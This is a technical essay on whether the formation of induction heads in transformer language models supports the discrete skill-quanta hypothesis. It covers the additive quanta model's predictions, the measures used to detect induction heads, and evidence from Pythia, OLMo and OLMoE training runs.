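# Induction head formation as a test of discrete skill quanta

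## Induction heads and the idea of skill quanta

Induction heads are components of transformer language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They let a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. They form early in training, over a short period, and researchers understand them better than almost any other part of these models. According to the skill quanta hypothesis, any neural network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. Induction is the most likely candidate for a quantum among known skills, so it is a good test of the hypothesis.

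### What the model predicts and what an attention head does

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word is usually one token, and a rare surname is usually several. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, or parameters, to raise the probability of the actual next token.

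The loss measures how badly the model predicts the correct token. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, measured in nats. The reported loss is usually an average over many tokens. A correct token given a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one given a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 on every token.

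Inside the transformer, each position in the text has its own vector, called the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token at that position, and every layer adds something to it. Within each layer, the multi-layer perceptron works on each position separately, while the attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes how an attention head works. The head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the key at each earlier position and turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. It then writes the weighted sum of the values into the stream at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions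 the head takes information from, and the values determine what information it takes.

### The induction circuit

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A reader expects "sat" to come next, and a transformer can make the same prediction using two attention heads in different layers.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one just before it. At "sat", it reads "cat" and writes a mark into the stream at that position showing that the previous token was "cat". In the same way, "on" gets a mark for "sat", and "the" gets a mark for "on".

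The head in the later layer is the induction head. At the second "cat", its query represents "cat", and its keys carry the information that the previous-token head wrote at each position about the token before it. The best match is at "sat", which follows the first "cat", so the head attends there and copies the identity of "sat" to the current position. This raises the probability that "sat" comes next. Once "sat" is added, the same two steps produce "on" and then the rest of the sentence.

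After a sequence A B … A, the induction circuit promotes B, whatever A and B are. A model can also learn from its training data which words tend to follow which others, but this doesn't help with a name the writer has just made up. The induction circuit works even if the pair has occurred only once, a few lines back. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens repeated in the same order, where stored knowledge of English is useless.

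An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers for this. The attention score between two positions depends only on what the stream holds at those positions, and all the heads in a layer read the stream as it was before that layer. In the first layer, the stream at "sat" holds nothing about the word before it, so no key there can match a query for "cat". An earlier layer must first add information about "cat" to the stream at "sat".

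Olsson and colleagues tested this reasoning by altering the architecture. They gave each head a trainable number that blends the key at each position with the key at the position before, producing a "smeared key". This builds in what the previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. One-layer models with smeared keys learned to predict better as the context grows longer, which ordinary one-layer models hardly learn to do. Models with two or more layers learned this earlier in training than their ordinary counterparts. The first result is good evidence for the mechanism. The second suggests that the skill takes longer to appear in ordinary models partly because two components must come to work together, which will matter for any theory of when the skill appears.

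The account is best supported for two-layer attention-only models, where researchers have traced the computation through the weights. In larger models the evidence is more indirect, and the heads do more. In a 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that copies random sequences and also attends from a word in one language to the matching place in a translation. It is therefore less obvious in such a model than in the cat example that "induction" names one skill.

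### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

The problem that quanta were meant to solve comes from scaling laws, the regularities by which loss falls as models get larger or train on more data. The fall follows a power law: each tenfold increase in size reduces the loss by roughly the same percentage. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, measured this on Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. Across the six smaller models, ten times the parameters meant about 17 percent less loss. (The seventh and largest model did not fit the line, and they left it out of the estimate.)

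Such a curve shows no sudden changes, yet particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Multi-digit addition, for instance, can be absent and then appear with somewhat more training or a somewhat larger model. A theory of what networks learn has to allow for both the smooth curve and the sudden appearance of some abilities.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) examines grokking, in which a network suddenly succeeds on new examples long after it has memorised its training examples. In the post, Neel Nanda, who had also worked on the induction head study, conjectures that every circuit in a large model forms in its own abrupt drop in loss, or phase change, and that the smooth overall curve is the sum of many small drops at different times. The post labels this as speculation but gives a small-scale illustration. A transformer learning to add five-digit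 numbers showed several kinks in its loss curve, and when Nanda split the loss by the six digits of the answer, each digit had its own phase change. Fifteen-digit addition produced sixteen phase changes.

The post also offers a reason for the abruptness, with the induction circuit as its main example. Training adjusts each weight to reduce the loss, and makes larger adjustments when the loss is more sensitive to that weight. The circuit needs a previous-token head to leave a mark and a later head to read it, and neither helps with copying without the other. Early on, improving either head alone barely affects the loss, so training changes both slowly. As one head develops, improving the other reduces the loss more, so the circuit forms faster and faster.

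In ordinary text, a previous-token head might be useful for something other than induction, so Nanda trained a small transformer on random tokens in which only a repeated stretch was predictable. The induction circuit still formed, even though the previous token alone carries no information about the next one in this data. He guesses that training starts from a crude substitute, such as a head that attends evenly to all earlier tokens and so passes on a little information about the previous one.

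Michaud and colleagues made the general idea quantitative. They suppose that predicting text breaks down into discrete pieces of knowledge and skill, called quanta by analogy with Max Planck's packets of energy. A network has either learned a given quantum or not, and its performance depends only on which ones it has learned. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns them in order, starting with the most useful. How often each quantum is needed follows a power law, with a few needed constantly and a very long tail needed rarely. A larger model or a longer training run gets further down the list. Each new quantum brings a sudden gain on the tokens that need it, but the gains get smaller, and averaging over all tokens produces the familiar loss curve.

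They showed that this can happen with an artificial task designed to suit it. The task had 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. The network's loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, mostly earlier for the more common subtasks, while the mean loss fell smoothly as a power law. This demonstrates that the mechanism works when the data consist of separate skills with the right frequencies, but it is not evidence that English has this structure.

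Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of several Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens of natural text. On some tokens the loss falls at one particular model size, as the theory predicts for tokens that rely on a single quantum. The researchers call these tokens monogenic, after traits that depend on one gene. They call the majority, which improve at several sizes, polygenic, supposing that several quanta contribute. They may be right, but this makes the hypothesis hard to refute from such curves, because almost any curve fits if a sudden improvement counts as one quantum and a gradual improvement counts as many.

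Nanda's conjecture and the quanta theory are easy to confuse, but they differ on what determines when a skill appears. Nanda conjectures that a skill appears suddenly because its parts depend on each other, which suggests that a skill with more parts should take longer to form. In the simplest version of the quanta theory, timing depends only on how often the skill is useful. The addition experiment cannot distinguish between the two, since every digit of the answer comes up equally often. Induction might, because it is both very widely useful and made of parts.

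### Why induction heads became the test case

Testing whether a skill behaves like a quantum requires a way to identify the skill without relying on the theory, and nobody has one for most supposed quanta. Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta by grouping tokens on which a model's gradients were similar, which yields plausible clusters but no circuits. Induction has a known circuit, a test that detects it, and a record of its formation during training. Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers and saw induction heads form in a narrow window early in the training of those with more than one layer. This leaves a visible bump in the overall loss curve. They point out that the emergence of something like arithmetic would be far too small to see there.

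Michaud and colleagues cited the formation of induction heads in 2023 as an encouraging case of a discrete transition. In a January 2026 essay, Eric Michaud called it the canonical sharp transition and suggested that induction might be the first quantum in the sequence.

Induction may not be the first quantum a model learns. Before induction heads form, according to Barez and colleagues, a model bases its predictions on how frequent tokens are, and this knowledge already lowers the loss. If that knowledge consists of quanta, induction is not the first of them; if it does not, the theory leaves out the earliest part of learning. The evidence better supports a more modest reading, that induction could be the first quantum among those that need more than one layer. In the small models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the loss curve stays close to that of a one-layer model until about the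 time of the bump, then diverges from it.

The abruptness of induction head formation is also weaker evidence for skill quanta than it looks. Barez and colleagues warn that a sharp change in an overall measure does not imply a sharp change in any single component. They cite controlled experiments in which many heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually while their combined effect appeared all at once. The quanta hypothesis predicts a sudden jump, but so do other accounts, so evidence favouring the hypothesis must come from cases where their predictions differ.

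One of these questions is whether induction heads form when the frequency of repetition in text implies they should, and before skills that are needed less often, as expected if usefulness sets the order of learning. An experimenter can also make repeated sequences half as common in the training data and check whether the circuit takes about twice as long to form, as it would if learning time were inversely proportional to use. The remaining question is whether the gain from induction adds to the gains from other skills, as the simple model requires. In that model the gains add up because each token depends on at most one quantum. But a change big enough to bend the whole loss curve must affect a very large number of tokens, and Michaud and colleagues' own evidence suggests that most tokens depend on several quanta at once.

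## What the additive quanta model predicts for induction heads

The additive quanta model is the simplest version of the quanta theory. It assumes that skills, or quanta, do not influence each other and that their effects on the loss add up. The network learns each skill at some point in training, and the average loss then falls by some amount. Both the point and the amount depend on how often the skill is useful.

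### Three assumptions and a power law

The model's three assumptions are that a network either has or lacks each quantum, that it learns quanta in order from most to least useful, and that the frequencies at which quanta are used follow a power law. Michaud and colleagues express these assumptions as equations.

If k is a quantum's rank in the list, the fraction of tokens that use it is

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

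The positive number α sets how steeply use falls off down the list. The denominator, the Riemann zeta function, is the sum of k^−(α+1) over every rank k, which makes the fractions add up to one.

Two simplifications turn this into a loss curve. Each token uses a single quantum, and every quantum helps equally, lowering the loss from b to a on the tokens that use it. A network with the first n quanta then has a loss of a on the tokens that use those quanta and b on all the others:

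Lₙ = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

Approximating the sum in brackets by an integral gives

Lₙ − a ≈ (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

The left side is the excess loss, which further learning could still remove, and it is proportional to n^−α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to network size, so the excess loss falls with size at the same exponent. The Pythia models gave an exponent of 0.083. At that value of α, a network needs about 4,200 times as many quanta to halve its excess loss.

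The assumption that every quantum helps equally mainly simplifies the model. Michaud and colleagues also worked through a case in which rarer quanta start from a higher loss, and the curve was still close to a power law. The assumption matters more for induction, because if quanta differ in how much they help, a quantum's usefulness is its frequency multiplied by its gain, and a skill that helps a lot on few tokens could come early in the list.

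### How long a quantum takes to learn

Michaud and colleagues give two rules for when a network learns a quantum. Under the first, which applies to training that goes over a fixed dataset many times, a network learns a quantum only if at least a threshold number τ of examples in the dataset use it. A dataset of D tokens holds about D × p examples of a quantum with use frequency p, so the rarest quantum the network can learn has p = τ/D.

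The second rule applies to training that sees each example once, which is closer to how developers train language models. The number of steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p, because the gradient at each step is an average over the batch, and a skill that matters to half as many tokens contributes about half as much to it. If the first quantum takes T steps, the k-th takes T × k^(α+1).

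The two rules are hard to tell apart at a fixed batch size, because every step processes the same number of tokens. Varying the batch size would separate them, if the threshold also holds for a single pass through the data. Doubling the batch size should halve the number of steps the network needs to learn the skill if learning depends on the number of relevant examples. If learning depends on the number of steps instead, that number should hardly change, since the average gradient stays the same size and only becomes less noisy.

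Both rules imply that the excess loss falls during training with exponent α/(α+1), which is 0.077 for an α of 0.083. Michaud and colleagues measured exponents between 0.037 and 0.06 from the training curves of the Pythia models. Language models therefore improve more slowly over training than the additive model predicts from how they improve with size. This mismatch is a reason to trust the additive model's orderings more than its exact numbers, though not to reject the model.

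### A task built to fit the model

The artificial task with 500 odd-or-even subtasks, which Michaud and colleagues call multitask sparse parity, meets these assumptions by construction. In each input, only one of 500 control bits is on, which selects the subtask, and the network must learn which three of the remaining bits matter. Solving one subtask does not help with another, so each subtask is a quantum.

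With α set to 0.4, the most common subtask makes up about 35 percent of the data, and the rarest about one example in 17,000, or roughly one per batch of 20,000. The networks had a single hidden layer and trained for 200,000 steps. Each subtask's loss dropped along a reversed S-curve, roughly in order of frequency, while the mean loss fell smoothly. Networks also learned more subtasks when they were wider or had more training data, although the order in which they learned them was less regular for width.

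Even here the timing did not follow the 1/p rule. Michaud and colleagues counted a subtask as learned once its loss was below 0.1 bits, and found that the learning time varied as p^−0.81. A subtask half as common took about 1.75 times as long to learn, whereas the rule predicts twice as long. The mean loss therefore fell faster than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29.

The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, may explain some of this. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated two independent skills of unequal frequency. With plain gradient descent, the time to learn the rarer skill grew roughly as 1/p. With a method that uses only the sign of each gradient component, the rarer skill was learned a constant time after the other, however rare it was. Adam, which Michaud and colleagues used and which is common for language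 models, fell between the two. When a real network was trained with Adam on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other, the rarer task took only about twice as long to learn. The 1/p rule is therefore best read as an upper limit on how much frequency should matter.

### Learning curves from an exact solution

Michaud and colleagues assume that quanta arrive in steps; they do not derive the steps from how networks train. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, do so for a simplified model of the parity task. Each skill has a strength R, which starts near zero and reaches S when the skill is perfect. The strength is the product of two trainable numbers, which stand in for two layers of a network. Because no input uses two skills, the loss splits into a separate term for each skill, and each one develops as if the others did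 not exist. (The loss here is squared error, which makes the equations solvable.) Under gradient descent in very small steps, with learning rate η,

dR/dt = 2ηp R(S − R)

Learning is slow at first because the gradient on each of the two numbers is proportional to the other, and both are small. It speeds up as they grow and slows again as R approaches S. With R₀ as the starting strength, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

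R/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1) e^(−2ηpSt))

Frequency enters only through the product of p and t, so halving the frequency stretches the whole curve in time by a factor of two. The wait before the rise and the duration of the rise both double.

The formula also shows how abruptly a skill should be learned. If its starting strength is a ten-thousandth of its final strength, the rise from 5 to 95 percent takes almost as long as reaching 5 percent. If it starts at a millionth, the rise takes about half as long as reaching 5 percent. Treating a skill as either learned or not learned is therefore an approximation even in this model, and it is more accurate the weaker the skill is at the start. The abruptness comes from multiplying two trainable numbers. A linear model with the same list of skills does not show it, so an S-curve by itself is not evidence that a skill is indivisible. Nanda's explanation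 of the induction circuit has the same form, with a previous-token head and an induction head in place of the two numbers.

Nam and colleagues fitted a single constant to a two-layer network that had learned one parity task, and used it to predict when such a network would learn each of five parity tasks. The predicted starting times were close, but the real network took longer to finish learning each skill because it builds a parity out of several neurons that develop at different speeds. They also trained a transformer on the task, and the time at which each skill reached 5 percent of full strength was proportional to 1/p.

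The equations imply that early quanta should be the easiest to see. Each skill's rise lasts a fixed fraction of the wait before it, but the gap between successive skills shrinks relative to that wait further down the list. Unless the starting strengths are extremely small, only the first few skills finish rising before the next one begins. An isolated jump in the loss curve must therefore come from near the top of the list, where Michaud places induction.

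### Five predictions for induction

The additive model makes five checkable claims about induction, and a different result would count against each.

1. Induction is absent, then present. A measure of the skill should stay near its starting value, rise once, and level off, with the rise taking no longer than roughly the wait before it. A slow climb through most of training would count against this, and so would a long halt at half strength. A pass is worth less than a failure here, because the solvable model shows that ordinary two-layer learning produces the same curve.

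2. Tokens that use induction improve in one step, all on the same date. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, write this as a loss that has one value before the network learns the quantum and a lower value afterwards. A token that needs several quanta should instead descend a staircase. The prediction fails if typical induction tokens improve in several separate steps, or if some kinds of repetition improve long before others. A single step is still not proof of a single unit, since, as Minniti and colleagues note, several computations learned together would look the same.

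3. The date at which induction appears follows its use frequency. Skills that text calls on more often should come earlier, and halving the frequency of useful repetition should delay induction, by a factor of two under the 1/p rule and by less with Adam. Three findings would count against this: a rarer skill that reliably comes first, a date that stays put when the frequency changes, or a delay much longer than the rule allows. So would a frequency below which induction never forms, however long the training, because the 1/p rule implies only that rare skills come late. An experimenter has to hold other things fixed, since *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) identifies batch size and context size as predictors of the date.

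4. The fall in mean loss equals p times the average gain on the tokens that use induction. In the model of Nam and colleagues, completing a skill lowers the mean loss by its frequency times the loss it removes on its own inputs. The prediction is empty if p simply means the fraction of tokens whose loss happened to change, because the equation then holds by arithmetic. To give it content, a researcher has to count the tokens beforehand, from the text alone, by finding where the current token has already occurred in the context. The count must include places where the earlier continuation is the wrong answer, since copying raises the loss there. The prediction fails if much of the fall comes from tokens outside the count.

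5. Other skills do not alter the date. This follows from treating skills as independent, additive contributions, which *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) describes as typical of the quanta hypothesis. If an experimenter removes another skill from the training data, or builds it into the network from the start, and induction moves although its own frequency has not changed, the prediction fails.

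The fifth prediction is the hardest to test cleanly. In the simulations of Liu and colleagues, unrelated skills delayed each other through the optimiser. When one skill's gradient is much larger than another's, it determines the sign of nearly every component of their sum. If the optimiser uses only signs, the smaller gradient then has almost no effect until the larger one shrinks. A shift in when induction appears could therefore mean that the skills compete for the same updates rather than that one is built from the other. The additive model includes neither effect, and each would require a different change to the model.

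Whether the fifth prediction holds also depends on what counts as one quantum. Olsson and colleagues used smeared keys to give networks information about the previous token from the start, and networks with two or more layers learned to use context earlier. If the previous-token head is a quantum of its own, that result contradicts the prediction. If it is one half of the induction quantum, the experiment only made the quantum easier to learn, and the prediction still holds. Even then, the additive model has no term for difficulty, because its learning times depend only on frequency. Versions of the theory with prerequisites add such a term.

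### What the Pythia exponent implies

For an α of 0.083, ζ(1 + α) is about 12.63, so the first quantum should apply to 1/12.63 of all tokens, or 7.9 percent. The second should apply to 3.7 percent, the third to 2.4 percent and the tenth to 0.65 percent.

Suppose induction is the first quantum and takes 1,000 steps to learn. Under the 1/p rule, the second quantum takes about 2,100 steps and the tenth about 12,000. If induction has a use frequency of 0.079 and the mean loss falls by 0.1 nats when it appears, the average gain on the tokens that use it must be 0.1/0.079, or about 1.3 nats, which corresponds to multiplying the probability of the correct token by about 3.5. If the gain on those tokens is much smaller, either the use frequency is wrong or something else improved at the same time.

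Directly counting how often induction is used would also place it in the list. If it helped on only 1 percent of tokens, about six more common skills should come before it. If it helped on 30 percent, it would be too common to fit anywhere in the list.

The figure of 7.9 percent is itself uncertain, because it depends on an exponent that different measurements put in different places:

| Basis for the estimate | α | Share of tokens using the first quantum |
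|---|---|---|
| Pythia loss against model size | 0.083 | 7.9% |
| Pythia loss over training | 0.038 to 0.064 | 4% to 6% |
| Sizes of gradient clusters | 0.24 | 21% |

The last row uses the clusters of tokens with similar gradients that Michaud and colleagues took as candidate quanta. They put the uncertainty of that slope at 0.2 or more, so 21 percent is a very loose estimate. The calculation also assumes infinitely many quanta. With a million, the share in the first row rises to 11 percent. Nam and colleagues ran into the same problem in simulation, where a model with 50,000 skills and an α of 0.1 deviated visibly from the ideal power law.

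The ratio between the first two quanta varies much less. Across all these values of α, the second quantum is a little less than half as common as the first. If induction is the first quantum, no other skill should be nearly as widely useful, and under the 1/p rule the next should take somewhat more than twice as long to learn.

Michaud and colleagues did not measure how often their own models use induction. When they searched for quanta by clustering gradients, they excluded every token that completed a three-token sequence already present in the context, because such tokens are quite common and because the method had trouble grouping them together in early experiments. The first reason fits a skill near the top of the list of quanta. The second is awkward for the theory, because tokens that rely on the same indivisible module should have similar gradients, but the failure may come from the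 method, which is crude.

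## How to detect and date the formation of induction heads

The additive model's predictions concern when induction appears and what changes at that moment, so testing them requires dating its appearance. To do this, a researcher chooses a measure of induction, saves copies of the network (checkpoints) as it trains, computes the measure on each copy and fits a break point to the resulting curve. Repeating this with a second measure shows how much the date depends on the choice of measure.

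### Measuring a single head

Most measures use the same kind of test text, n random tokens followed by the same n tokens in the same order. Let a(i, j) be the attention weight that a head at position i gives to position j. The head's prefix-matching score is

PS = (1/n) Σ a(i, i − n + 1), for i from n + 1 to 2n

The token at position i first appeared n places earlier, so an induction head should attend to position i − n + 1, just after that first appearance. A score of 1 means the head puts all its attention there. Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 random tokens four times and averaged over ten such texts. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* uses two copies of a 50-token sequence.

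A head can score high by chance when the context is short, because its attention weights sum to one and are divided among few tokens. The Georgetown researchers simulated random attention and found that, to beat chance at the 1 percent level, a head needs a score of 0.72 with a context of four tokens and 0.16 with sixteen.

The score also doesn't measure what the head does with the token it attends to. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attend to the right token but fail the test for copying.

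Logit attribution measures the copying. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. Let z be the head's output at some position, W the matrix that writes this output into the residual stream, and U the matrix that turns the stream into logits. The head's direct contribution to the logit of every token in the vocabulary is then

c = z W U

The researcher subtracts the mean of c, sets negative values to zero to get c⁺, and takes the share that goes to the correct token:

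LA = c⁺(correct token) / Σ c⁺(t), for all tokens t in the test text

The copying score misses whatever a head contributes through later layers. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues found in their 40-layer model has a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1. They suspect that later layers process its output further.

In small attention-only models, a researcher can also look for induction heads in the weights, by checking whether a head's queries and keys favour positions whose previous token equals the current one. Olsson and colleagues found that this test agrees well with the prefix-matching score, but the test detects only one mechanism. They saw signs in GPT-2 of a second, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the next position. The prefix-matching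 score detects both mechanisms because it depends only on where the head attends.

All of these measures test exact repetition, but induction heads do more than that. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes replacing an induction head's attention with a simple rule that attended to exact single-token matches and to the first token of the text. This recovered about 65 percent of the head's loss reduction, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10 percent. Even in this two-layer model, about a quarter of the head's usefulness came from something else.

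### Measuring the whole model

Two further measures use the same repeated text but look at the model's predictions:

Copying accuracy = (1/n) Σ [1 if the model's top prediction is xᵢ, otherwise 0]

Mean rank = (1/n) Σ rank(xᵢ)

Both sums run over the second half of the text. The correct token is xᵢ, and its rank is its place in the model's ordering of the vocabulary, where 1 is best.

Accuracy measures only how often the model ranks the correct token first. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the correct token could rise from last place to second without changing accuracy. Mean rank would reflect that improvement, but it can also improve without induction. For example, a model could favour every token that has already appeared in the text without learning anything about their order. With 50 random tokens, it would rank the correct one about 25th on average, compared with about 25,000th for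 random guessing.

The in-context learning score uses ordinary text instead. If L(k) is the average loss on the k-th token of the context, the score is

ICL = L(50) − L(500)

A score of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The score includes every benefit of a longer context, including knowledge of the topic and style, so it cannot identify induction. It is also a difference, so an improvement that is equal at both positions does not change it. Olsson and colleagues found that the score settled near 0.4 nats in models from two layers up to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models predicted better throughout the context. The larger models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Choosing other pairs of positions made little difference.

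### From a curve to a date

Checkpoints have to be close together around the change, but the researcher doesn't yet know when it happens. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* used 30 checkpoints over a billion training tokens, with one every million tokens from 1 to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million after that. This schedule covers a wide range with few checkpoints, but the token count doubles between checkpoints from 10 to 20 million and from 100 to 200 million. Gaps that large could hide the delay that the 1/p rule predicts for a skill made half as common.

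To date emergence from the scores, the researchers fitted three connected straight lines, for the flat start, the rise and the plateau, and took the point where the first two lines meet. Others use the steepest part of the curve, or the first checkpoint where the score exceeds a threshold. These definitions give different dates. In the solvable model, a skill that starts at a ten-thousandth of its final strength takes about 1.5 times as long to reach half strength as to reach 5 percent. Training runs can still be compared if the same definition is used for each, because a change in frequency stretches the whole curve. Comparing dates from studies that use different definitions is much less reliable.

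The choice of measure can matter even more. In one of the Georgetown runs, prefix matching, logit attribution and mean rank all changed at about the same time, and accuracy followed slightly later. This delay depends on the batch size. The researchers fitted a separate regression to the dates from each measure. For a context of 1,024 tokens, the regressions imply that accuracy starts to rise after about four times as many steps as prefix matching with batches of four sequences, but after at most about one and a half times as many with batches of 512. Dating induction by accuracy alone would therefore exaggerate how much larger batches speed up the formation of the heads.

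### The original observation

Olsson and colleagues were the first to record the change across many models, training each of their 34 transformers once. In those with more than one layer, the in-context learning score was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens, reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and then stayed level. Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window. Before this window, a model's loss largely stopped improving after the 50th token of the context. Afterwards, the loss kept falling at later tokens. The window was also the only part of training where the loss curve was not convex, meaning that the loss began to fall faster instead of more slowly.

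One-layer models showed none of these changes, so they serve as a control. All the models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order, so an unusual stretch of text cannot by itself explain the bump. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, cannot by itself explain it either, because the one-layer models were trained on the same schedule. The schedule could still have influenced the date, since the learning rate in the small models was increasing until 1.5 billion tokens and induction heads formed between about 1 and 3 billion. Olsson and colleagues also trained small models on books alone and saw the same pattern.

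The evidence on how sudden the change was is better for the small models than for the larger ones. The small models have 200 checkpoints each, about 50 million tokens apart, which is enough to trace the rise. The larger ones have only 14 or 15, with the step count doubling between checkpoints. Most of them have consecutive checkpoints at 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens, so the window from 2.5 to 5 billion contains only one. These checkpoints are enough to show that the change was over within a few doublings of training, but not to show its shape. Olsson and colleagues point out that two changes coinciding is weaker evidence when there are only 15 points in time.

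Whether a rise looks sudden also depends on the horizontal axis. On a linear axis covering 300 billion tokens, a rise that occurs between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens takes up less than 1 percent of the width and looks almost vertical. A logarithmic axis stretches early training and compresses late training, so a late change can look sudden even if it takes a hundred billion tokens.

Under the additive model, the standard is how long the rise lasts compared with the wait before it. A rise from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens lasts as long as the wait, so induction only narrowly meets the first prediction.

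### Three later models

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads through the training of three models with about a billion active parameters each. Pythia 1B trained on the Pile text collection, and OLMo 1B trained on another, DCLM. OLMoE 1B-7B also trained on DCLM, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses about a billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. Xu examined about ten checkpoints per model, using random 256-token sequences in which one pair of tokens began to repeat.

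Xu's measure, selectivity, divides a head's attention to the correct position by its average attention to the other positions. A head counts as an induction head if its selectivity is at least 50. In a 256-token sequence, that means giving the correct position at least roughly a sixth of its attention. The same method finds attention sinks, which are heads that attend mainly to the first token regardless of the text. The table gives the first checkpoint at which each model reached each of four milestones, in billions of training tokens.

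| Model | Three induction heads | Two-thirds of the final induction heads | All the final induction heads | Half of all heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 | 6 | 80 | 300 |
| OLMo 1B | 23 | 10 | 3,048 | 264 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 | 41 | 1,677 | 419 |

The Pythia date is too late, because the main series of checkpoints jumps from 1.1 to 6.3 billion tokens. When Xu tested the threshold separately, one head already had a selectivity of 125 after 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. The first induction head in Pythia 1B therefore crossed the threshold between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens. OLMoE's date is only an upper limit, because its first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens.

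Induction head formation is harder to date in OLMo. Xu's recall figures show one of its three final heads passing the threshold by 2 billion tokens, which contradicts the paper's statement elsewhere that induction first appears at about 10 billion. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* excludes the OLMo models on the grounds that their first checkpoint, which it puts at 4 billion tokens, probably comes after the change. If Xu's later dates are correct, that guess is wrong for OLMo 1B. The threshold may also be strict enough to miss weaker induction heads in the early checkpoints.

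The recall columns show how quickly a model acquires its final heads, not when it acquires the skill. In all three models, only about a third of the heads in the combined set of those that pass the threshold first and those that pass it at the end of training belong to both groups. OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from selectivities of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, while a later head rose from 25 to 165. A researcher who traced OLMo's three final heads backwards would conclude that the circuit was complete only at the end of training. Using the best head at each checkpoint avoids this mistake.

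Xu also removed some of the heads that later lost the induction pattern. In Pythia, removing them when the pattern first appeared lowered copying accuracy by 10 percentage points. Removing them at the end of training, when they had become attention sinks, had no more effect than removing random heads from the same layers. In OLMoE, removing such heads at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 4 points. The two strongest of these heads had become duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its previous occurrence. Another OLMoE head was a duplicate-token head throughout and never had an induction selectivity above 1, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads. Identifying heads by their attention to the copied token therefore misses some that copying depends on.

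These losses are large relative to the models' performance, because at the end of training the intact models got only 4 to 5 percent of the copied tokens right. Accuracy must have exceeded 10 percent when the heads formed, because removing some of them lowered it by 10 points. Pythia's strongest head still kept its selectivity, which was 172 early on and 182 at the end. Both measures show that induction appeared, but they differ on what happened afterwards. Xu had only one training run of each model, so what happened to any particular head may be specific to that run.

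Because the components that do the copying change over time, a theory of quanta has to treat the ability to copy as the quantum, rather than a fixed set of components. This is compatible with the additive model, which describes what a network can do without specifying which parts do it.

The timing of attention sinks helps to show whether the early jump reorganises attention in general. Half the heads had become sinks only after 11 times as many tokens in OLMo, and 21 times as many in OLMoE, as it took to form three induction heads, so most sinks belong to a later stage of training. But this compares a few induction heads with half of all heads, so it doesn't show which type appeared first. That order remains unknown in OLMoE and Pythia, because about 3.5 percent of OLMoE's heads were already sinks at its first checkpoint, as were 11 percent of Pythia's at 6 billion tokens.

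Xu describes the growth of sinks in OLMo as a sharp transition, from 7 percent of heads at 117 billion tokens to 70 percent at 264 billion. The two checkpoints are neighbours on a logarithmic scale, but they are 147 billion tokens apart, several times the training OLMo needed to form its induction heads. The growth could have been steady between them.

### Whether the measure creates the jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that a sudden improvement can come from the way researchers score a model. Suppose a task requires five correct tokens in a row, and the probability of getting each one right rises steadily from 50 to 90 percent. The probability of getting all five right rises from 3 to 59 percent, so a score that counts only complete answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Their argument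 concerned models of increasing size, but it applies equally to a single model during training.

Copying accuracy is open to this objection because it doesn't reflect improvement until the correct token ranks first. The prefix-matching score is less open to it because it is a continuous average, but the objection can still apply. A head converts its raw attention scores into weights with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose 100 positions start with equal scores, and the score of the correct one rises steadily by 2 points every thousand steps. Its weight goes from 1 percent to 7, 36 and then 80 percent. The prefix-matching score would then show a jump even though the raw attention score had grown at a constant rate.

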